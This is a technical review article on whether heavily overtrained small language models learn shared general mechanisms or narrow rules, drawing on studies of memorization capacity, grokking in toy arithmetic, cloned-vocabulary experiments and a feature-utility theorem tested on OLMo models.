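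Basareh and colleagues doubt that storage grows in proportion to parameters. They trained one-layer models on random facts such as (Paris, capital of, France), showed them every fact up to 40,000 times, and searched for the narrowest network that learned them all. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But the embedding table also grew with the number of facts, and they left it out of their parameter count, so the result doesn't mean that a fixed set of weights can hold exponentially more. A 16-bit weight can't hold more than 16 bits in any case. In a single pass through web text, where most passages appear once, a model probably stores much less than 3.6 bits of verbatim text per parameter.

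### Text against weights

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1.7 billion parameters can hold 6.1 billion bits. The loss law gives the amount of information in the training text that such a model fails to predict. A loss of 2.407 nats per token is 2.407 / ln 2 = 3.47 bits per token, which is multiplied by the number of training tokens to get the total.

| Tokens per parameter | Training tokens | Loss in bits per token | Information left unexplained | Multiple of capacity |
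|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 billion | 4.31 | 7.3 billion bits | 1.2 |
| 20 | 34 billion | 3.47 | 118 billion bits | 19 |
| 6,500 | 11 trillion | 3.10 | 34 trillion bits | 5,600 |

Above about 0.8 tokens per parameter, the training text contains more information than the weights can store. A model trained by Chinchilla's rule, at 20 tokens per parameter, is already far past that point, so increasing the ratio to thousands crosses no new threshold. Even if each parameter could store 16 bits, the limit would rise only to about 4 or 5 tokens per parameter.

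Most of the unexplained information also comes from the unpredictability of text, which no mechanism could remove. The avoidable loss totals 29 billion bits at 20 tokens per parameter and 5.3 trillion at 6,500, or about 5 and 860 times the model's capacity. Even these totals don't measure how much storage the missing knowledge would need, because a rule that takes a few hundred bits to store can reduce the loss slightly on each of millions of tokens.

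An overtrained model sees more examples of rare patterns than a Chinchilla-length one and has more time to learn. A pattern that appears once in 10 billion tokens turns up about 3 times in 34 billion tokens and 1,100 times in 11 trillion. If a model must see a fact about 100 times to store it, it could learn one this rare only in the longer run. As training continues, more patterns appear often enough to be learned, and they compete for the same weights. A mechanism that forms slowly also gets hundreds of times more text to form on. Neither difference depends on the model becoming full.

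### From a full model to shared mechanisms

Morris and colleagues mention a theory that would explain why memorization falls. Once a model can't store passages one by one, it is "forced to share information between datapoints", and this produces generalization. This is close to the sharing view, but their measurements can't confirm the stronger claim that the model develops shared mechanisms. Their method counts any information the reference model also has as generalization, whether it comes from a neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 or a circuit that performs addition. A model that replaced memorized passages with thousands of narrow rules would therefore show the same fall in memorization.

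A full model can also leave things out. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats training as writing a message in two parts, the model itself and the remaining text encoded with the model's help. When the model's length is limited, the shortest message puts the most common regularities into the model first, such as syntax, then widely repeated facts, then rarer ones. Whatever doesn't fit stays in the second part as loss. Pan and colleagues tested this on invented biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. Small models learned only the people who appeared most often, and they failed to learn facts below a certain frequency, which depended on model size, even after sufficient training. The facts were unrelated to each other, however, so the models had little opportunity to learn shared mechanisms.

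Training favours whatever reduces loss most per bit of storage. Suppose a narrow rule takes 100 bits, applies once in 10,000 tokens and saves 2 bits each time (all figures here are invented). It saves 0.0002 bits per token of text, or 0.000002 per bit of storage. Suppose a general mechanism takes 5,000 bits, applies once in 1,000 tokens and saves 3 bits each time. It saves 0.003 bits per token, or 0.0000006 per bit of storage. The general mechanism saves 15 times as much in total, but the narrow rule saves more than three times as much per bit of storage. When a model's storage is full, training should therefore favour narrow rules like this one for as long as it can find them. Training for longer multiplies both savings by the same amount, so the narrow rule still saves more per bit of storage.

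More data can even push a model away from a general solution. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) scores each solution by adding its length, counted once, to its prediction errors, which grow with the number of examples. With few examples, a crude shortcut has the lowest total. With more, a more complex and more accurate general rule does. With more still, adding special cases for particular sources of data lowers the total further, but these may fail on new sources.

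They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, where a network had to decide whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5. The colour of the digit was an easy but unreliable clue, while small watermarks were reliable within the training data but hard to memorize. The networks moved between solutions in the order the theory predicts. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes a similar shift in models trained on a limited variety of tasks, which started with a general strategy and later replaced it with one that memorized the tasks. A small language model limits the length of the solution more strictly than either setting does, but both show that more training on its own doesn't favour generality.

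Sharing has a clear advantage when a model would otherwise store the same thing several times. For F identical copies of one mechanism, the formula from the adder example implies that sharing saves room if routing each format to a single shared copy takes less than (F − 1) / F of the room the mechanism takes. This limit is half for two formats and seven eighths for eight.

Basareh and colleagues found that networks needed less room for sets of facts that included symmetric relations, where (A, r, B) always comes with (B, r, A), or facts that followed from two others, than for unrelated facts. This is the best evidence here that limited capacity can lead a network to exploit structure. But the researchers searched for the best training settings and showed the networks every fact in every batch, whereas a language model sees many facts only a few times and gets one training run.

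The value of the room that sharing saves depends on how the model uses it, and the loss law gives a rough estimate. Adding one parameter lowers the loss by a × A / N^(a+1), so a million extra parameters would lower the 1.7-billion-parameter model's loss by about 0.00006. A merger that freed a million parameters would be worthwhile only if it raised the loss by less than that. The expression doesn't contain D, so the estimated benefit doesn't rise with tokens per parameter and is the same after 34 billion tokens as after 11 trillion. The sharing view, however, needs the pressure to compress to continue through a long run.

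That could be a fault in the formula, which assumes that model size and data contribute separately. Kricheli and colleagues note that a newer law, Farseer, adds a term for the interaction between them, and that its developers report much smaller errors when extrapolating.

### Why training may miss the shorter solution

Gradient descent improves a model in small steps, so it can fail to merge two working copies of the same mechanism. Merging them frees weights, but the model gains nothing until those weights have learned something else, and the loss may rise in the meantime.

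Developers often add weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, but this is not the same as favouring solutions with short descriptions. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a small weight can still carry a lot of information in its later digits.

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) compared training objectives on a compact network that solved a formal language task correctly. Training with standard weight penalties would move away from this network, because it was not at an optimum of those objectives. It was at an optimum when the objective counted the bits needed to describe the network, but that objective has no usable gradient, so ordinary training can't minimize it. The paper could examine only part of the space of possible networks, so better optima may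 exist under the standard penalties.

Howe and Wingate show that merging copies can be hard even for a model that has learned how they correspond. They gave models with several vocabularies many passages in two versions, one after the other, like a text and its translation. The models soon translated almost perfectly, but in most cases they still treated the vocabularies as separate. A network with 14.7 million parameters began to merge its vocabularies only when it had eight of them. Strong weight decay lowered this threshold to six, so it may help once something else connects the copies. At about a billion parameters, a model with eight vocabularies improved only when such pairs made up half of its training data.

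The dependence on the number of copies fits the routing formula, in which each additional copy makes sharing more worthwhile. However, if routing took little capacity, the formula would favour sharing even between two vocabularies, and the models did not merge two vocabularies at all. Addition in digits and in English words also involves few copies, though natural text offers more cues for connecting them.

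## Toy tasks where the general rule is known

Nobody has a list of the general mechanisms a model could learn from web text, so it is hard to tell whether a trained model has found one. In a toy task, the general rule is known in advance. Researchers choose a rule such as addition, train a small network on some of the possible problems, and test it on the rest. A network that has only stored answers fails the held-out problems.

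The usual toy task is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. The set of problems is finite, so researchers can test a network on all of them. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained networks that got every training problem right and nearly every held-out problem wrong. After much more training on the same problems, the networks solved the held-out ones too. This late generalization is called grokking. It seems to support the view that heavy training produces shared mechanisms, because a general rule appears after long training.

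### Why a rule can replace a table

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe a competition between a circuit that memorizes the training answers and a circuit that computes the rule. Weight decay favours whichever circuit gives confident answers with a smaller weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The norm needed to memorize grows with the number of examples, but the norm needed to compute the rule stays the same. If the rule needed 30 units and memorizing needed 1 unit per 100 examples (invented figures), memorizing would need the smaller norm below 3,000 examples and the rule would need the smaller norm above. Above this critical dataset size, the network still memorizes first because it learns the memorizing circuit faster, and training then slowly shifts weight to the rule circuit.

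"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" tests its account on addition modulo 113 with one-layer transformers, small versions of the type of network used in language models. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not. The account also predicts that a network can lose a rule. To test this, networks were trained on all the problems until they solved every one, then on only a small subset. Below a critical subset size, accuracy on the other problems fell almost to zero, and the strength of weight decay did not change that size. A general mechanism may therefore need continued variety in the data to persist.

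Varma and colleagues acknowledge that networks also grok without weight decay, though more slowly, and suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar bias. Later work has mostly challenged the use of weight norm to measure a solution's efficiency. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) replaced weight decay with other penalties, including one that pushes most weights to zero. The networks still grokked, and under that penalty their ordinary weight norm rose while they generalized. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model in which late generalization can occur without weight decay.

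Two other papers explain the effect of weight decay differently. According to *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and stops a network from lowering its loss just by scaling up its outputs. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes grokking to the size of each training step relative to the size of the weights, a ratio that rises as weight decay shrinks the weights.

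Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tried to settle the dispute by holding the weight norm at a chosen level throughout training. Networks grokked at every level they tried, but raising the norm by a tenth of its usual value at grokking roughly doubled the time to grok. So in these networks the weight norm affects when the rule takes over, but grokking doesn't require a particular norm. Adding a normalization layer, which rescales a network's internal activity, altered the effect. Most language models have such layers, so weight norm is probably a poor guide to what happens inside them.

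A network can also learn a general rule without storing it compactly. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same method for modular addition in circuits ranging from a small part of the network to nearly all of it, depending on the training procedure. Under the sharing view, learning a general rule should also save space.

### Memorizing can be too slow

A small language model lacks the spare capacity that these grokking networks had. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye varied the size of networks trained on modular division to see when a network memorizes before it generalizes. Dividing 3 by 5 modulo 7 means finding the number that gives 3 when multiplied by 5. The answer is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. A prime p gives p × (p − 1) such problems. Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers on a random half of them and tested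 on the other half. Their main comparison covered ten primes and networks of about 17,000 to 2 million parameters, with ten random seeds (different starting points) for each combination.

They define the generalization time as the number of epochs until a network solves 99 percent of the held-out problems. To measure memorization, they train an identical network on random answers that contain the same amount of information, because a network trained on the original task may learn the rule while it fits the training problems. They define the memorization time as the number of epochs until the network gets 99 percent of the random answers right.

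The method of Morris and colleagues gives an estimated capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter for these networks. For p = 113, the training half has 6,328 problems, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits, or 43,300 bits in total. A network should therefore need about 55,000 parameters to memorize all the answers.

As the networks grew, Song and Ye saw three kinds of outcome:

| Network size | What happens in training |
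|---|---|
| Too small | The network fails on both training and held-out problems |
| Intermediate | The network learns both together, with no delay |
| Large | The network memorizes first and generalizes later, so it groks |

For several primes, the smallest networks that solved the task had slightly fewer parameters than memorization should require. This suggests they learned something more compact than a table of answers, but the estimate of memorization capacity is based on what networks managed to store, so it isn't a strict upper limit.

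A network can also generalize without delay when it has enough capacity to memorize the training answers. With p = 107, a network of about 137,000 parameters could have stored those answers nearly three times over, yet at least one of its ten runs showed no delay. If networks learned a rule only because they lacked the capacity to memorize, this one should have memorized first in every run.

Song and Ye's explanation is speed. Let f be the fraction of a network's capacity that the answers would fill. Memorization time was close to

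T = 12.07 × e^(11.1 f)

epochs, whatever the particular network and dataset. At f = 0.1 this gives about 37 epochs, and at f = 0.5 about 3,100. In a further test at f = 0.56, neither of two runs had memorized its data after 30,000 epochs. Memorizing therefore becomes impractically slow well before a network is full. Generalization also speeds up with size, but less steeply, so beyond a certain size memorization is faster. Across the ten primes, the size at which the two times crossed was closely related to the size at which grokking began in every seed (a rank correlation of 0.99), but it was typically 48 percent too high.

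A larger prime gives a network more problems to memorize, and a network large enough to memorize them quickly also finds the rule quickly. Song and Ye fitted formulas for the memorization time and the rule-finding time to primes from 97 to 139, then extrapolated. The formulas predict that above a prime of about 168 (uncertainty range 149 to 193), no network of any size will consistently memorize first. At 193, 197 and 199, no size they tried memorized first in all ten seeds. But five networks did at 173, 181 and 191, and at 197 one network memorized first in eight of its ten runs, though by only an epoch or two. When they cut the training share at 197 from half of the problems to 40 percent or less, some sizes again memorized first consistently, as expected if a smaller dataset is quicker to memorize.

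Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout, which randomly disables part of the network, but measured held-out accuracy without it. This difference favours the idea that small networks generalize before they memorize. When they also measured memorization without dropout, it appeared two to fourteen times faster, with the largest gap in the narrowest networks. Some networks that appeared to generalize at once may therefore have memorized their training problems first.

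### Four held-out sums

Barron and White's experiment is often the first that comes to mind as evidence that limited capacity forces a network to learn rules. From the 200 possible additions and subtractions of two single digits, they held back 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5 and trained on the other 196. They tested each held-out problem ten times. They also trained networks on 50 capital cities, and on both tasks together.

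| Parameters in the arithmetic runs | Held-out answers correct, arithmetic alone | Capitals recalled, capitals alone | All additions correct, both tasks mixed | Held-out answers correct, both tasks mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 31.2% | 0 of 40 |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 95% | 0 of 40 |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 98% | 0 of 40 |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 98% | 0 of 40 |

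The first column of results is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on four closely related problems. Two have the same answer, and the answers to the other two differ only in sign. A network could get 5 + 7 right by interpolating between 5 + 6 = 11 and 5 + 8 = 13. Barron and White tested each network every 250 steps over 30,000 steps and reported its best score. That score included the held-out problems, so each network had about 120 chances to get them right. The 5,260-parameter network got a couple of the held-out additions right early in training but later got them wrong.

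The comparison between sizes also has problems. Barron and White trained the largest network with a learning rate (the size of each training step) a thousand times smaller than the others'. When they extended its training to 1.5 million steps, they lowered the rate by another factor of ten, and the network still solved none of the held-out problems. The pattern held when they repeated the main experiment with the same weight decay and dropout for every network, but they report only one result per size in each setting.

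Results from a single training run can be unreliable on these tasks. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on modular arithmetic and repeated each experiment with several seeds, usually ten. Three striking effects seen in single runs disappeared with more seeds. Changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order of rounding errors, flipped the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, but the average success rate stayed about the same.

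Ootani's results also suggest that apparent capacity limits may come from training on too small a share of the possible cases. When the network trained on about 8 percent of the 10,000 problems of the form (a × b + c × d) modulo 10, none of ten seeds generalized. The same network solved the task almost perfectly when it trained on 40 percent. On simple addition modulo 10, all ten seeds generalized, in a network more than twice the size of the smallest one that failed for Barron and White. The tasks are not identical, and Ootani's network had first trained on a little web text, but the result makes it doubtful that size alone caused the failures.

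The smallest network may also have had room to memorize the answers. Each answer in Barron and White's arithmetic task is one of 19 values, so a table of 196 answers takes at most 196 × log₂ 19, or about 830 bits. At Song and Ye's 0.785 bits per parameter, 1,460 parameters hold about 1,150 bits. That estimate is rough because it comes from a different kind of network. If it is about right, the table would fit but would fill nearly three quarters of the network, a level at which Song and Ye found memorization extremely slow. Slow memorization would then explain the result better than a lack of room.

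The network did not learn general addition, because it failed on sums with numbers above 9. Barron and White call its success narrow extrapolation. The test was harsh, because the network had never seen a two-digit number before the equals sign, and 196 single-digit lines were unlikely to teach it how to handle one. A general adder can fit in a network of about this size. In a public challenge to build the smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy, Papailiopoulos reports an early entry with 1,644 parameters, and later entries are much smaller. The network's small size therefore did not prevent it from learning general addition, but it also did not lead it to do so from single-digit sums alone.

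### Rules and facts in the same weights

The mixed runs are closer to language modelling, since a language model has to store facts and rules in the same weights. Because the two competed for space, the smallest network's accuracy on addition fell from 100 to 31 percent, and it recalled only 2 percent of the capitals.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, saw a similar effect when they mixed modular addition with a pure memorization task. Accuracy on held-out sums stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times larger than addition alone required. The network learned the rule sooner when they kept the parameters for the two tasks separate. In this experiment, limited capacity delayed learning the rule, which is the opposite of what the sharing view predicts. Barron and White's largest network failed even on arithmetic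 alone, so its failure probably has a different cause, perhaps its low learning rate.

Huang, Hu and colleagues also trained networks too small to memorize all their data, as small language models are. When trained only on addition, such a network first memorized part of the training set and then began to generalize, which coincided with a rise in its training accuracy. Learning the rule reduced the training loss directly, so this explanation for generalization doesn't depend on weight decay. But the networks generalized only partly, at a speed that depended on the random seed. Larger networks also needed less data to generalize. One with a hidden size (width) of 64 reached nearly perfect accuracy from 3,000 examples, while one with a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000.

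### The gap between toy tasks and pretraining

Barron and White's smallest network processed at least 18,000 characters per parameter over its full run, a ratio in the range of the heavily overtrained language models. But its dataset contained only 1,764 characters, about 1.2 per parameter, so it made some 15,000 passes over them, while SmolLM2 made about two over its text. A toy network benefits from a memorized answer each time the same problem recurs, so the long period of memorization that precedes grokking has no close counterpart in single-epoch pretraining.

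The delay reported in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* is a different phenomenon for this reason. The paper counts a training passage as memorized once the model's loss on it becomes and stays low. In a nearly single-pass run, that can happen before the model has seen the passage, because it can predict the passage from what it learned elsewhere. In a toy task, this would count as generalization. The reported delay is between low loss on training text and better benchmark scores. The researchers measured those scores after giving each saved version of the model some extra training in following instructions.

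Long training may also matter less when the data are varied. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) compared transformers before and after grokking on tasks that require combining facts. Both followed the same reasoning paths, and the grokked models showed only limited transfer to new facts. When the training data contained enough examples of facts being combined, models that stopped training as soon as they had fitted the data did equally well. This suggests that long training makes up for a shortage of varied examples, so a language model that reads trillions of mostly new tokens should gain more from their variety than from the length of the run.

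Toy tasks differ from language most in what the general rule competes against. In modular arithmetic, a network either stores answers or computes them, and Varma and colleagues say that the sudden switch in grokking depends on there being no circuits between these two extremes. Language has a great many such intermediate circuits. The neuron in Llama-3-8B that responds to answers between 150 and 180 also works on sums the model has never seen, so a test on held-out problems would count it as generalization. Toy tasks can therefore show that a crowded network learns rules rather than a lookup table, but they rarely show whether it would learn one general rule rather than many narrow ones.

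## Small models trained to a plateau on web text

Two 2026 studies examine this question on web text rather than toy tasks. Both trained small models, mostly far past Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, on text into which the researchers had built a known structure. Howe and Wingate wrote the same language in several codes and measured whether learning it more than once carried a penalty. Huang and colleagues added rare tasks and measured which models learned them.

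### The same English in up to eight vocabularies

A tokenizer replaces each token of a text with a number. Howe and Wingate trained one with 16,384 tokens and made further vocabularies by adding a multiple of 16,384 to every number. If "apple" is token 500 in the first vocabulary, it is token 16,884 in the second and 33,268 in the third. They divided the text equally among the vocabularies. A model trained on c vocabularies can learn English once and map each vocabulary onto it, or learn English separately for each one.

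Every model trained on about 131 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, over about a million steps of 131,072 tokens each. Extra vocabularies add rows to the tables that store weights for each token, so a model with eight vocabularies has more parameters, and fewer training tokens per parameter, than the same network with one.

| Parameters with one vocabulary | Tokens per parameter | Chinchilla multiple | Parameters with eight vocabularies | Tokens per parameter |
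|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 109,000 | 5,500 | 8.5 million | 15,400 |
| 2.5 million | 52,400 | 2,600 | 17.2 million | 7,600 |
| 5.8 million | 22,600 | 1,100 | 35.1 million | 3,700 |
| 14.7 million | 8,900 | 450 | 73.4 million | 1,800 |
| 41.9 million | 3,100 | 160 | 159 million | 820 |
| 984 million | 133 | 7 | 1.39 billion | 94 |

The layers between the token tables do the computing, and their size doesn't depend on the number of vocabularies. In the 14.7-million-parameter model, they have only 6.3 million parameters.

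At all six sizes, the final loss rose with the number of vocabularies. The 14.7-million-parameter model levelled off at 3.93 nats with one vocabulary, 4.09 with two and 4.24 with four. The 0.31-nat increase from one vocabulary to four means the model typically gave the correct next token 27 percent less probability. Learning was also slower with more vocabularies. The 41.9-million-parameter model needed 5.0 times as many steps to reach a loss of 4.5 with eight vocabularies as with one.

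Howe and Wingate tested whether a model with two vocabularies learns English less efficiently only because each vocabulary receives less text. They varied the contents of the second vocabulary. When it held random tokens, the model learned English as efficiently as a model with one vocabulary, although English made up only half of the training data. When it held Russian or a second copy of English, the model learned English less efficiently. The loss therefore comes from competition for the weights, and a second copy of English competes with the original as a foreign language does.

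### A better solution that training misses

Giving matching tokens the same starting values removes the penalty for extra vocabularies, so the same networks can represent a merged solution. Howe and Wingate found this with two and eight vocabularies at 14.7 million parameters, and with two vocabularies in three smaller models.

In another experiment, they took a finished model with one vocabulary, duplicated its token tables to make two, four or eight, and trained it for 20,000 more steps. The loss jumped, returned to its old level within about 2,000 steps and stayed there.

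So the merged solution is also stable once in place, but ordinary training did not reach it even at 109,000 tokens per parameter. This is strong evidence against the sharing view's prediction that copies merge as tokens per parameter rise. But the experiment with copied values doesn't show how separate copies could merge, because those models never had separate copies.

Training on pairs of matching passages in two vocabularies rarely led the models to merge the vocabularies either. The 14.7-million-parameter model learned to translate within about 60,000 steps, when its loss on the second passage fell below 0.04 nats. But with fewer than eight vocabularies, its loss on ordinary text barely changed or rose slightly. This translation only requires looking up each earlier token's partner, which a model can probably do without involving the separate copies of English it uses for prediction.

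Weight decay helped only in combination with these pairs. Without them, varying its strength from 0 to 0.2 changed the final loss by less than 0.03 nats. When pairs made up three quarters of the data, the strongest weight decay brought a model with six vocabularies down to about 4.07 nats, while a model with five stayed near 4.34 at every strength. A model with eight vocabularies, trained with weight decay and with pairs in a quarter of the data, reached 4.035 nats, lower than any model with two vocabularies, which had fewer copies to merge.

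A more direct intervention by Howe and Wingate showed the same pattern. They added a second training objective, which rewards the model when its middle-layer activity for a passage in one vocabulary is more similar to its activity for the same passage in another vocabulary than to its activity for 31 other passages. The table gives the 14.7-million-parameter model's loss above the single-vocabulary level. The figures for ordinary training with six and eight vocabularies are calculated from the published percentages.

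| Vocabularies | Extra loss in ordinary training | Extra loss with the second objective | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.160 | None |
| 4 | 0.310 | 0.228 | 26% |
| 6 | About 0.37 | 0.063 | 83% |
| 8 | About 0.42 | 0.067 | 84% |

The threshold isn't fixed. With two vocabularies, comparing each passage with 511 others instead of 31 removed 43 percent of the extra loss.

These results give some support to the sharing view, because merging became easier as duplicates took up more of the network. But every model trained for the same number of steps, so the pressure to merge came from the number of copies. Even eight copies did not merge without outside help.

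In the billion-parameter model with eight vocabularies, the extra loss fell from 0.35–0.44 nats to 0.19–0.24 nats once pairs made up half of the data. With two vocabularies, pairs raised it from 0.15 to 0.24 nats. This model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so it provides little evidence about heavy overtraining.

### One fact in two formats

Duplicated knowledge also occurs within a single language, as when an encyclopedia entry and a quiz question state the same fact. Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and wrote each fact ten ways as part of a biography and ten ways as a question and answer. They then trained models with 35 million parameters and tested whether the models could complete the biographies.

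| Training data | Biography facts recalled |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Biographies and questions in separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
| Biographies and questions in one ordinary vocabulary | 18.8% |

These are averages over three random seeds. The models trained on questions answered nearly all of them correctly, but their biography recall collapsed, and it was worst when the formats shared their tokens. If a model stored each fact once and used it for both formats, adding the questions should have reduced recall only a little.

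Howe and Wingate conclude that the formats compete for capacity and that the less ambiguous one wins. Lack of storage is probably not the whole explanation, because at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model of this size could hold about 8,400 bits per person, far more than a short list of attributes needs. Interference between updates could produce the same result. The test also repeated its facts thousands of times, unlike single-epoch pretraining, so it shows that duplicates can compete but not how often they do in web text.

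### How far to trust the cloned vocabularies

Howe and Wingate removed the cues that natural languages share, and they also limited their models to 64 tokens at a time, which leaves little context for detecting a correspondence. They used a constant learning rate of 0.00002, about a fifteenth of Huang and colleagues' starting rate, to keep long runs stable. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training, which tends to reduce the loss further, so the plateaus may not be the lowest these networks could reach. Each result except the biography test comes from one seed. Loss rises with more vocabularies at every model size, so that finding is fairly secure, but the exact thresholds at six and eight vocabularies are less certain.

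An earlier study, *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024), removes some of these doubts. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues also trained models on cloned vocabularies, a method they credit to two 2020 papers, one by Karthikeyan K and colleagues and one by Dufter and Schütze. Their main model had 85 million parameters outside its token tables and a context of 512 tokens. They trained it on 1.2 billion tokens of English books, with a learning rate that started thirty times higher than Howe and Wingate's and then fell.

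Their perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, was 21.9 with one vocabulary, 26.1 with two and about 35.5 with ten. This means the loss rose by 0.18 nats with two vocabularies and 0.48 with ten, close to the 0.15 and 0.42 that Howe and Wingate found for two and eight. The short context and low learning rate therefore can't explain the increase.

Duplicating the vocabulary hurt performance relatively more as training got longer. Schäfer and colleagues' model reached a perplexity of 22.2 after 3.6 billion tokens split evenly between two vocabularies, slightly worse than a model with one vocabulary reached after 1.2 billion. The 3.6 billion tokens are only about 42 per parameter outside the tables, so this trend covers the early part of the range that matters for overtrained models.

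Two changes did lead to sharing. With ten equal vocabularies, the model predicted text in each one as well as a single-vocabulary model trained on 1.7 times as much text in that vocabulary, so the copies must share something. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that limited capacity forces this sharing, and they cite Dufter and Schütze for a similar finding.

An unequal split also helped. When 90 percent of the text was in one vocabulary and 10 percent in another, the rare vocabulary benefited as if it had twice as much text. Matching tokens also became more alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.28 against 0.02 for the equal split. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.)

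The order of the training text also affects how much a model shares. One run of 2.4 billion tokens used the 90 to 10 split in its first half and the reverse in its second, so each vocabulary received half of the text overall. Its perplexities were 22.8 and 20.4, compared with 23.3 for both vocabularies when a network of the same size trained on the same amount of text with an equal mixture throughout.

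When Schäfer and colleagues tested English and French, the same reversal of proportions did not improve both languages, and the benefit to the rarer language shrank or disappeared with longer training. The dominance of English in web text therefore might not make it a more favorable setting than an equal split.

### Which features a small network keeps

Common patterns, like duplicates, can use up a small model's capacity, and Huang and colleagues worked out which patterns take priority. They start from the term of the loss law that depends on model size, which remains however much text a model sees. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model that trained forever could match a compute-optimal model up to about seven times its size. The law doesn't explain what a larger model learns that a smaller one can't.

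Huang and colleagues answer this exactly for a simple network that must perform several tasks while passing all its information through N internal numbers. N is the network's width. Task k makes up a fraction π_k of the examples. Its answers depend on several features of the input, and feature j accounts for an amount λ_kj of the variation in those answers, which can be called its strength. The theorem states that the network with the lowest loss keeps the N features with the highest utility, where

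utility = π_k × λ_kj

Every feature the network keeps lowers the average loss by exactly its utility, so a network with room for N features does best by keeping the N with the largest utility.

Suppose a common skill makes up 95 percent of the examples and a rare skill 5 percent. Each has features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The frequencies are invented, and the strengths follow a pattern that Huang and colleagues used.

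| Feature | Frequency × strength | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Common skill, strongest | 0.95 × 1 = 0.950 | 1 |
| Common skill, second | 0.95 × 1/4 = 0.238 | 2 |
| Common skill, third | 0.95 × 1/9 = 0.106 | 3 |
| Common skill, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 = 0.059 | 4 |
| Rare skill, strongest | 0.05 × 1 = 0.050 | 5 |
| Common skill, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 = 0.038 | 6 |

A network of width 4 learns four features of the common skill and nothing about the rare one. The fourth feature is a minor refinement of something the network already does well, but it is useful so often that the network learns it before any feature of the rare skill. The first feature of the rare skill appears at width 5. More training doesn't change the ranking of the features, since the frequencies stay the same. When Huang and colleagues trained some of these networks for a million steps instead of 100,000, the networks still didn't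 learn the tasks they had no room for.

The theorem covers tasks that have no features in common. If two tasks shared a feature, its utility would be the sum of its utilities for each task. Suppose two rare skills each make up 5 percent of the examples and share their strongest feature. Its utility would be 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, enough to displace the fourth feature of a common skill that makes up the other 90 percent, which has a utility of 0.056. So the lowest-loss network favours features that serve several rare skills, as the sharing view predicts. But the cloned vocabularies show that gradient descent may not find that network.

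### Rare skills in real pretraining

Huang and colleagues then tested the idea with OLMo, a family of language models with a public training pipeline. They trained five sizes, which they call 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text. They state that they did not test overtrained language models, but by their published parameter counts, a full run gives even the largest model 45 tokens per parameter, and the smallest models far exceed Chinchilla's ratio.

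| Model | Actual parameters | Tokens per parameter at 210 billion tokens | Chinchilla multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 7.0 million | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| 20M | 28.8 million | 7,300 | 370 |
| 300M | 371 million | 570 | 28 |
| 1B | 1.28 billion | 160 | 8 |
| 4B | 4.71 billion | 45 | 2 |

These ratios apply to runs that used passages of 4,096 tokens. Some experiments used shorter passages and therefore fewer tokens in the same number of steps.

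The planted tasks used 100 randomly chosen tokens, each standing for a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, each example had two of these tokens followed by a third that meant "true" if the first number was smaller and "false" otherwise. In "address analyze pony", "pony" meant "true". The other task was addition modulo 100. Half of each task's 10,000 possible examples were used to test whether a model had learned the rule.

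Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies. When modular addition was frequent, only the larger models learned it well. In the comparison task, the effect of size depended on how rare the examples were. At roughly 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes improved at the task along nearly the same path as their general language ability improved, so a small model needed only more training. At about one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving at the task one after another while the larger ones continued.

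To separate rarity from forgetting, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same and changed only the spacing, inserting N examples every N batches, with N from 1 to 100. Small gaps made almost no difference, but larger gaps raised the model's loss on the task. They explain this with a simplified analysis of a single neuron. If training on common text pulls the neuron away from the rare task, it keeps roughly e^(−2ηG) of what it had learned after G common updates, where η is the learning rate. If η were 0.001, for example, 82 percent would remain after 100 updates and 14 percent after 1,000.

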